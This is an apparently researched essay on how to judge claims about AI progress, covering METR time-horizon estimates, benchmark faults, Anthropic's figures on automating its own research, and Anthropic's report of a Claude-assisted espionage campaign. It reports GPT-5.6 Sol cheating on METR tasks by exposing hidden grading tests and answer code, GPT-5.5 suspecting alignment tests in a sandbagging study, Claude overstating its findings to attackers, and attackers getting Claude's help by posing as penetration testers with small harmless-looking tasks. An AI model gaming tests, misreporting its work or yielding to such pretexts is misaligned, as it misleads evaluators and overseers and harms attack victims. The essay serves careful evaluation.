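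The choice of test matters as much as the choice of harness. OpenAI's launch table also includes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. Astra scored 61.2 on it, Sol 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. Someone who saw only that row would think Astra was barely better than Sol. However, that version of the index may have been poor at separating the strongest models, as Artificial Analysis replaced it the next day with one that has harder tasks.

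### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the measurement people most often use to project when AI will reach a given level. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and co-authors at METR (2025) introduced the measure. Estimating a time horizon takes four steps.

1. People with relevant expertise carry out a set of software tasks, and METR records how long each task takes them.
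2. The model attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds at each.
3. METR fits a curve to the results that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The chance usually falls as tasks get longer.
4. METR finds the point at which the curve crosses 50%. The human time at that point is the horizon.

The curve is a logistic one, which can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

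Here *t* is the time a person takes to do a task, *p* is the model's chance of completing it, *h* is the horizon and *β* controls how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 1/2. Suppose, for simplicity, that *β* is 1 and a model has a horizon of 11.3 hours. It would complete 92% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 2.8-hour tasks and 25% of 34-hour tasks. It would fail half of the 11.3-hour tasks, so it isn't reliable on tasks of that length. The horizon measures how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works on them.

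METR can accurately estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if its test set has plenty of tasks above and below that length. The set is beginning to have too few tasks that the best models fail. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. David Rein of METR said of such results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

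### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating made the problem much worse when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR reported three results in a post that OpenAI had the right to approve before publication.

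| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The results differ so much because few tasks are long enough to show where Sol starts to fail. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of these tasks. The curve then depended mostly on shorter tasks, and the upper end of the interval reached 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

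Treating cheating as failure is sensible because Sol didn't do the task, and an employer who asked for a working program would not want a copied answer key. But it may understate what Sol can do, since Sol might have completed the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Leaving the attempts out avoids that mistake, but is fair only if Sol would have done about as well on those tasks as the curve predicts from the other tasks. Counting cheating as success is hardest to defend for a test of software skill, because it gives credit for finding the answer instead of producing it.

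METR concluded that none of the three was a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores. This judgement is reasonable, but those scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was testing.

Cheating had affected METR's results before, but by less. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for the earlier GPT-5.4, then about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and disallowed successes that came from exploiting the scoring. Those estimates differ by a factor of about two, while the highest and lowest results for Sol differ by a factor of at least 24.

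### From a horizon to a date

To turn a horizon into a forecast, people pick a target length and assume that horizons keep doubling at a steady rate. If *D* is the doubling time in months and the target is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, then

months to wait = *D* × log₂(167 / *h*)

Starting from 11.3 hours, the ratio is 14.8, which takes 3.9 doublings. At four months each, that is about 16 months.

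| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if each takes 4 months | Wait if each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 3.9 | 16 months | 27 months |
| 71 hours | 1.2 | 5 months | 9 months |
| Over 270 hours | None | Already passed | Already passed |

Counting from June 2026 at the faster rate, the same test of the same model implies that AI reaches month-long tasks in October 2027, in November 2026, or before METR finished the test, depending on which estimate is used. The 11.3-hour estimate alone has an interval of 5 to 40 hours, which implies a wait of 8 to 20 months at that rate.

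Requiring a higher success rate also pushes the date back. With the simple curve above, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Reaching month-long tasks at 80% then takes two more doublings, or another 8 to 14 months.

Both doubling times come from METR's data. Ziegler and colleagues found a doubling about every seven months from 2019, and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the recent rate at about 3.5 months by combining METR's trend for 2024 and 2025 with its trend for 2025 alone. The post's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had made quick gains by expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, while it was a small part of their computing costs. As that part grows, each further multiplication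 becomes more expensive. The post also allowed that doublings could get faster if AI speeds up AI research.

A doubling of an AI system's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task gets harder by the same amount each time the time it takes humans doubles. Tasks hardly got harder for AI as their length increased from about 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

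Lee's figures suggest that this does not explain the recent speed-up. The best horizon rose from 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, mostly across the easy stretch, and doubled about every six months. It then rose to about 12 hours by February 2026, across the harder stretch, and doubled about every three and a half months. Even if the true figure for February was 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the doubling time was still under five months.

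### Whether the tasks resemble real work

The calculation also assumes that METR's tasks represent the work people care about. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that they don't. METR acknowledged that a computer can grade every task in its original study, that none involves dealing with other people or agents, and that a mistake has severe consequences in few of them. Witkin adds that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. If skilled people were twice as fast as that sample, every horizon would halve, which would add only one doubling, or four to seven months, to the timeline. The difference between tests and real work could have a much larger effect.

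In November 2026, OpenAI reported on real tasks that its researchers gave to AI agents. In October, agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On this evidence, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's research was roughly three hours, although the company by then had a newer model than Sol. Going from three hours to a working month would take 5.8 doublings, or 23 months at the faster rate and 41 at the slower one.

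In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He is probably right about the level of ability. He also argues that the length of real-world tasks AI can complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than one would expect from the charts.

At 50% success, the pace seems closer to METR's trend. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. With three and six hours as typical lengths, the same simple curve gives a horizon of about 0.9 hours in March and about 3 hours in October, a doubling roughly every four months. This is a rough calculation from OpenAI's own estimates of success and task length. Lee gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 3 hours on METR's tests, which would put agents' performance on OpenAI's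 real work about 14 months behind their performance on the tests.

METR has tried to make its tests more like real work. It published its newest evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and others that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Longer tasks should help with the problem that made Sol's result so uncertain. But estimated human times are weaker evidence than measured ones, and errors in them directly affect the time horizon.

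Some abilities kept improving exponentially in the new results, but models were still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results matter for forecasts of automated AI research because deciding what is worth testing is a large part of a researcher's job. They also fit Newsroom America's explanation for the gap, which is that companies can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

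### Faulty questions and leaked answers

A benchmark can also mislead because its questions or grading are faulty. OpenAI's playbook lists incorrect answer keys, ambiguous instructions, missing files and unfair grading as common faults. Most of these lower a score, because a model can give a correct answer and still be marked wrong. Other faults raise it, such as an answer file that the test's designers forgot to remove.

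*METR Time Horizons* reports that METR updated its time-horizon task set, removing flawed tasks and adding longer ones. OpenAI's playbook notes that METR then re-evaluated models with the new set. Without that re-evaluation, someone comparing an old result with a new one could mistake a change in the test for progress in the models.

Leaked answers are harder to detect. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and descriptions of old flaws are widely available online. OpenAI was concerned that its models had seen some of them, so it built a new version from flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The newer flaws may simply be harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had memorised the old ones. But Astra's perfect score doesn't mean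 that it can exploit any flaw it reads about, though it did outscore Sol on both versions.

A test score doesn't show the most a model can do, even if the questions are sound and the model hasn't seen them before. The playbook cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget.

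A model could also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reasons to think that a high score might block its release or lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly. But its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of those runs, compared with none of the comparison runs. Its honest answers are weaker evidence, then, of how it would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

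OpenAI recommends that every test report state the claim the test is meant to support, the exact system and budget, how the evaluators checked for cheating and leaked answers, and how any confirmed cases changed the score. METR's post on Sol did the last part well, because it gives all three results and lets readers choose between the rules themselves.

OpenAI's launch post for Astra was less transparent. Fortune compared archived copies of the post and found that OpenAI changed five of its published figures after launch, TNW reports. The rate of false statements listed for Astra on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score listed for Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, harness and run. Vincent Sunn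 Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise one.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy looked for details of the false-statement test in Astra's system card, the document in which OpenAI reports its testing. They found very few, and couldn't find the number of questions. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the brief drop to 2% was meaningful. The drop could easily be chance on a test of 100 questions, where it would mean about two fewer wrong answers, but not on a test of 10,000, where it would mean 220 fewer.

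## Claims that AI already does much of the companies' own research

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures about the work their models do inside the companies. OpenAI claims to have built an automated research intern, and Anthropic has published more detailed figures. These claims matter because a model that speeds up AI research helps produce the next model sooner, and that model may speed up the research further. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people.

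### Claude's share of the code and the research

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and that its engineers were shipping, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The Decoder (2026) put Claude's share at over 90% in its headline about these figures. Anthropic's formal figure was lower than the "pretty much 100%" that its employee Boris Cherny had claimed in a January post.

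Merged code is reasonable to count because an engineer has accepted it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes follow-up work in which code from AI agents often passed automated tests but rarely passed a person's review. However, only Anthropic can check the count, including how the count handles lines that Claude drafted and an engineer rewrote.

AI can also write a large share of the code while speeding up research only slightly. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 10 of them writing code and the other 30 choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and working out what the results mean. If Claude does 80% of the coding without taking any of the researcher's time, the same work takes 32 hours, which makes the researcher 1.25 times as fast.

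In September Anthropic published an index of how far Claude has automated the company's research. The index sorts work into levels by how much of it Claude does. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work and people supervise. By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is a weakness because they might give Claude too much credit. But if the models regularly credited Claude with work that people led, the February figure would have been higher than 1%. So if Anthropic rated both months the same way, most of the rise is probably real, unless newer kinds of work are harder for the models to rate accurately. The exact figure of 26% is less certain than the fact that the share rose.

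Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure how fast research progresses. Claude's share could rise because a team gives it a study that it finishes no sooner than a person would. As with code, the share could also rise because Claude runs small experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run.

### METR's review of the February risk report

Anthropic makes its most formal claims about automated research in its risk reports, which present its arguments about how dangerous its models are. The February 2026 report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic treats AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it understands AI research best. It argued that Opus 4.6 was nowhere near automating research in general because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level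 researcher at Anthropic.

Anthropic could no longer show this with tests, because its models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, describes the survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher, within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

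Five of the 16 first gave some other answer. Anthropic messaged those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no, though it told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

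METR graded its objections by how much they mattered to the conclusion.

| Objection | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer covered every probability from 0 to 50% | Significant |
| Staff are probably poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| AI could speed up AI research dramatically without automating all of it | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would provide early warning for other fields | Significant |
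| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant, but METR dropped it from an updated review because it expected a correction |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording hinted at the answer Anthropic wanted | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |

The survey's most serious weakness is that its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic could have reported the same result whether all 15 respondents put the chance at 1% or at 40%. A 40% chance that a model can replace junior researchers within three months would hardly justify calling the risk very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

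The survey's framing was a less serious problem, but easy to avoid. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that it was one of the main inputs on whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level at which Anthropic promises stricter safeguards. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up messages, and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard to change an answer.

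METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. The verdict is less comforting than it may sound because Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model.

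Todd repeated the faulty count in his post *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, writing that no one in the survey thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher even with three months of work on its tools. He contrasted this with a later survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next and much stronger model. In that survey, one of 18 researchers thought the model could already do the job, and four gave it a 50% chance with three months of work. Opinion probably did shift between the two models. But if Todd had compared the first answers in both surveys, the counts would have been five out of 16 for Opus 4.6 and five out of 18 for Mythos Preview.

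### What developers believe and what trials find

METR distrusted the survey partly because of an experiment it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took them 19% longer with AI.

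METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models now speed developers up instead of slowing them down, according to data METR published in February 2026. The same update explains why METR no longer trusts the method. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make the work much faster and didn't want to risk having to do it by hand. The study therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and its raw results probably understated the speedup. Many developers also now run several agents at once. A developer who finishes four tasks in one afternoon may record three hours for each, which looks slow even though the afternoon was very productive.

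The finding about people's beliefs has held up better than the finding about speed. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. METR also took an early look at some respondents' public work and thought that especially high estimates were plausibly too high.

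Estimates inside Anthropic have risen much faster. Todd reports that its researchers put their median gain from Opus 4.6 at 2 times in February, and their gain from Mythos Preview at 4 times. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model were reporting an average gain of about 12 times in informal Slack polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that people put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person doesn't translate into the same gain for the company.

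The polls may still be useful for comparing models. If the same people exaggerate by about the same factor in each poll, the exaggeration cancels out and the newest model really did double the gain, but nobody has tested whether the factor stays the same.

### The August report and METR's November findings

In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged code and that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company rated the risk from automated research as "low" but was noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because models had maxed out its best tests.

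Anthropic has set a threshold at a factor of two. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. The company therefore had a reason to find that it was still below the threshold, but also a reason to make its progress look fast, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

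On 5 November, METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research and, separately, the results of 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR had read both the private and public versions of the risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

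METR's verdict in November was harsher than in May, when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion but faulted the evidence for it. It now said that the company's public description of its progress understated it. The subject had also changed. The February report was about whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and METR objected that research could speed up dramatically long before that happened. By autumn, METR was mainly measuring this speedup.

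METR's best estimate was that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main evidence METR could publish, which comes from the AECI. This is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

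METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 times given in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, partly because METR included new models that only Anthropic's staff could use, three of which finished training between July and October. Someone who looked only at models on sale would have seen less of a change. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, which explains part of the gap between it and METR, but METR also criticised the report's account of what was already happening.

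METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers largely have to trust the estimate.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its own line is less clear than the headlines suggested. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks it has, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy. But the line is a doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI alone. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to be 2.25 times, which is well within METR's range. METR's estimates are too rough to show with any confidence whether Anthropic has crossed the line,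 which is a good reason for the company to act as though it has.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, did not contest METR's findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply, in which he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including an assessment of where the company stands against its policy.

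METR's estimate is somewhat more credible because the team had to change its mind to reach it. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### From faster workers to faster progress

A company's staff can be 12 times as productive while its models improve only twice as fast, because research needs computing power as well as labour. Making researchers faster with AI doesn't increase the supply of chips to match, so if they have ten times as many ideas to test on the same computers, most of those ideas have to wait.

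Todd gives two estimates of how much this matters. He thinks that a productivity gain of 1.6 times, Greenblatt's estimate of the true gain from Mythos Preview, would speed up overall progress by about 1.2 times. Anthropic estimated that a gain of 4 times would speed up progress by less than 2 times. A simple formula fits both:

speed-up in progress = (gain in productivity)^*a*

Here *a* measures how much of progress depends on labour, on a scale from 0, where faster workers make no difference, to 1, where progress speeds up as much as the workers do. Todd's first pair of numbers gives an *a* of about 0.39.

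| Gain in researchers' productivity | Whose estimate | Speed-up in progress if *a* is 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Greenblatt, for Mythos Preview | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | Anthropic staff, for Mythos Preview | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 2.6 times |

The formula can also be used to estimate productivity from pace. If AI has raised the pace at Anthropic to 1.8 times what it would otherwise be, its researchers are about 4.5 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is far less than the 12 times they reported, but far more than sceptics believed in the spring. This estimate is rough because *a* comes from one analyst's rule of thumb and may change as companies buy more chips or as AI gets better at choosing which experiments to run on them.

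The bigger doubt is whether the index itself measures progress. METR gave two reasons why it might exaggerate progress. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. For example, if Anthropic gained 10 points a year in that period and 19 a year afterwards, it would now be improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but less than 1.5 times as fast as a typical company that had been gaining 13 a year.

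Some evidence for this second explanation already existed in the spring. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. Naam converted the same scores to Epoch's scale to compare them with other companies' models, and Mythos Preview then fell roughly on the existing trend, according to Todd's post and a reader's comment on it. Anthropic had been behind, so part of its jump may have been catching up. In May, Todd thought that this or an unusually large training run was the most likely explanation. But catching up would explain a single good model better than a year of fast progress, and METR has since ruled out faster growth in training compute.

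The index can also miss progress. The August report described Model 2, a model for internal use only. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August report, points out that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the AECI, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. If Anthropic built Model 2 mainly to do research, as thezvi suspects, a broad index understates the ability that matters most for speeding up the next model.

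### What outsiders can measure for themselves

Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate its index for models it hasn't released. In its November essay OpenAI suggested perplexity as a yardstick for progress, and this is at least a quantity with a fixed definition. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next, then

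perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, which is the same uncertainty as a choice between eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and 1 would mean perfect prediction.

Dated perplexity scores would let outsiders see whether a company's models had begun to improve faster. Measuring perplexity requires no human grader and no pass mark that could be disputed. But scores are comparable only if every model is tested on the same text, tokenized the same way, and none was trained on that text. Outsiders could repeat the measurement only on models whose developers let them see the probabilities, which excludes unreleased models. Perplexity is also a poor measure of the gains that matter most for automated research, which come from reinforcement learning. Such training can make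 a model much better at finishing long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

Outsiders can also test a model's research ability by giving it a research problem. METR gave an early version of Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem with no published solution. The model found four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6, according to hugobowne in *METR*. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement those insights. But the model was poor at judging which ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

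Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took research questions from two unpublished projects for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the original researchers to judge the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the projects, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. Two projects are too few to give a success rate, but they show that an agent can carry out every practical step of a study and still fail to produce research that experts accept.

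These results are compatible with Claude leading a quarter of Anthropic's research, because "leading" includes work that people supervise, and supervisors can supply the judgement the agents lack. Anthropic's researchers similarly told METR that AI speeds them up mainly as an assistant and cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though they saw signs that this could change soon. Kirgis and colleagues tested models that anyone could buy, while Anthropic's staff were by then working with stronger ones that outsiders can test only with the company's permission.

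## The espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025

A report that people have misused a model should be easier to check than a figure about a company's own research, because the victims have records too.

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published a web post and a 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it calls GTG-1002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people it catches abusing AI. The report describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September. The attackers used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run programs, to target roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. To get Claude's help, they posed as staff of cybersecurity firms testing a client's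 defences and gave it small tasks that each looked harmless. Over ten days Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. In a web post with the same title as the report, the company added that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. It also wrote that it had "high confidence", a phrase missing from the full report, that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

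Verifying Anthropic's account requires separate evidence for the attack itself, Claude's share of the work, the group's identity and the claim that it was the first attack of its kind. For example, a victim's records could confirm the break-in without showing how much of it Claude carried out.

### How researchers check a threat report

Security companies publish threat reports partly so that others can look for the same attacker. The most useful part is usually a list of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an intrusion, such as a network address or the digital fingerprint of a file. If a report lists an address the attackers used, a bank can search its own logs for it. A match alerts the bank that it may have been attacked too, and gives everyone else evidence for the report's claims that doesn't come from the company that published it.

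| Evidence | What others can do with it | In Anthropic's November 2025 publications |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | Search their own systems for the attacker | None |
| Techniques, coded to a shared catalogue | Compare the attack with those of known groups | A general description without codes |
| Confirmation by victims | Compare the company's account with separate records | No victim named |
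| A second company's data | See the same attacker from another position | None cited |
| A government's attribution | Draw on intelligence that companies lack | None cited |

An offensive security specialist known as djnn says threat reports typically include codes from MITRE ATT&CK, the usual public database of attackers' tactics and techniques, as well as addresses, file fingerprints and the names of tools. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes djnn as saying that "not a whole lot of the information is verifiable" in Anthropic's report.

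Other companies had recently published better reports. Five weeks earlier, the security firm Volexity had published techniques and indicators for a group it calls UTA0388, believed to have links to China. Volexity had no access to an AI company's logs, so it inferred the group's use of language models from nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of the campaigns. It acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove this. The Stack notes that OpenAI's October 2025 report on malicious uses of its models also matched attackers' behaviour to ATT&CK.

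### Whether the attack happened

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators and that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". He concluded that defenders could do nothing with the report. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

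Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. "Within private circles, we are sharing," he said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. This answers part of Beaumont's complaint, because some defenders did get usable information. But a hospital or small company outside those circles got nothing, and neither did anyone trying to check Anthropic's account.

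Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the exact wording that fooled Claude, since it might help someone else fool Claude or a rival's model. The case for withholding network addresses is weaker. The attackers already knew that Anthropic had banned their accounts, so they would have learned little from a published list, and Volexity's report shows that security firms do publish such lists about similar groups.

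Some critics thought Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had built its AI strategy around models anyone could download. The Stack also recalled that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, had written that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws with trivial prompting. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix for it. Clinton replied that he had written for a broad, non-expert audience.

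That episode is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's claims about what Claude can do, but it is weak evidence that the company would invent an attack. A month after the report, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, repeated the main claims under oath to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham testified that Anthropic had notified the affected organisations, worked with the authorities and shared technical indicators with partners, including rival AI companies. If Anthropic had invented the campaign, it would have had to mislead several groups that could expose the lie, including some of its competitors.

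The report also includes facts that an advertisement would probably leave out. Most of the break-ins failed. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic was blunter about these errors in the full report, which says Claude "frequently overstated findings", than in the web post, which says it "didn't always work perfectly".

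The attack very probably happened, but outsiders can't tell how serious it was. Anthropic never said how many successes it meant by a "handful". If it meant four or five, the attackers breached about one target in seven. Press coverage sometimes made the campaign sound worse. CyberScoop's article, for example, opens by saying that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but that is the number Anthropic said the group had targeted.

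### What "80 to 90%" measures

Anthropic has used the same percentage to describe several different things.

| Where the figure appears | What Claude did 80 to 90% of |
|---|---|
| Summary of the full report | "Tactical operations" |
| Main text of the full report | "All tactical work", with people supplying 10 to 20% of "total effort" |
| Web post | "The campaign" |
| Graham's spoken testimony | Work that previously required people |
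| Graham's written testimony | The campaign's tasks |

These phrases could easily give different percentages. "Tactical operations" seems to leave out choosing the targets, which people did, while "the campaign" seems to include it. "Total effort" might also include building the software that directed Claude. Klein told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system and that people had to do it.

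The share of an attack attributed to AI depends heavily on the measure, as an invented example shows. Suppose attackers spend 200 hours building software to direct an AI model, then use it against one company. The attack takes 1,000 actions, such as looking up a machine on the network or opening a file. The model carries out 900 of them and people carry out 100. The attack also involves 20 decisions that shape what happens next, such as whether to break in and which data to take. People make 12 of these and the model makes 8. The model runs for 38 hours, and people spend 2 hours supervising it.

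| What is counted | Model | People | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Decisions | 8 | 12 | 40% |
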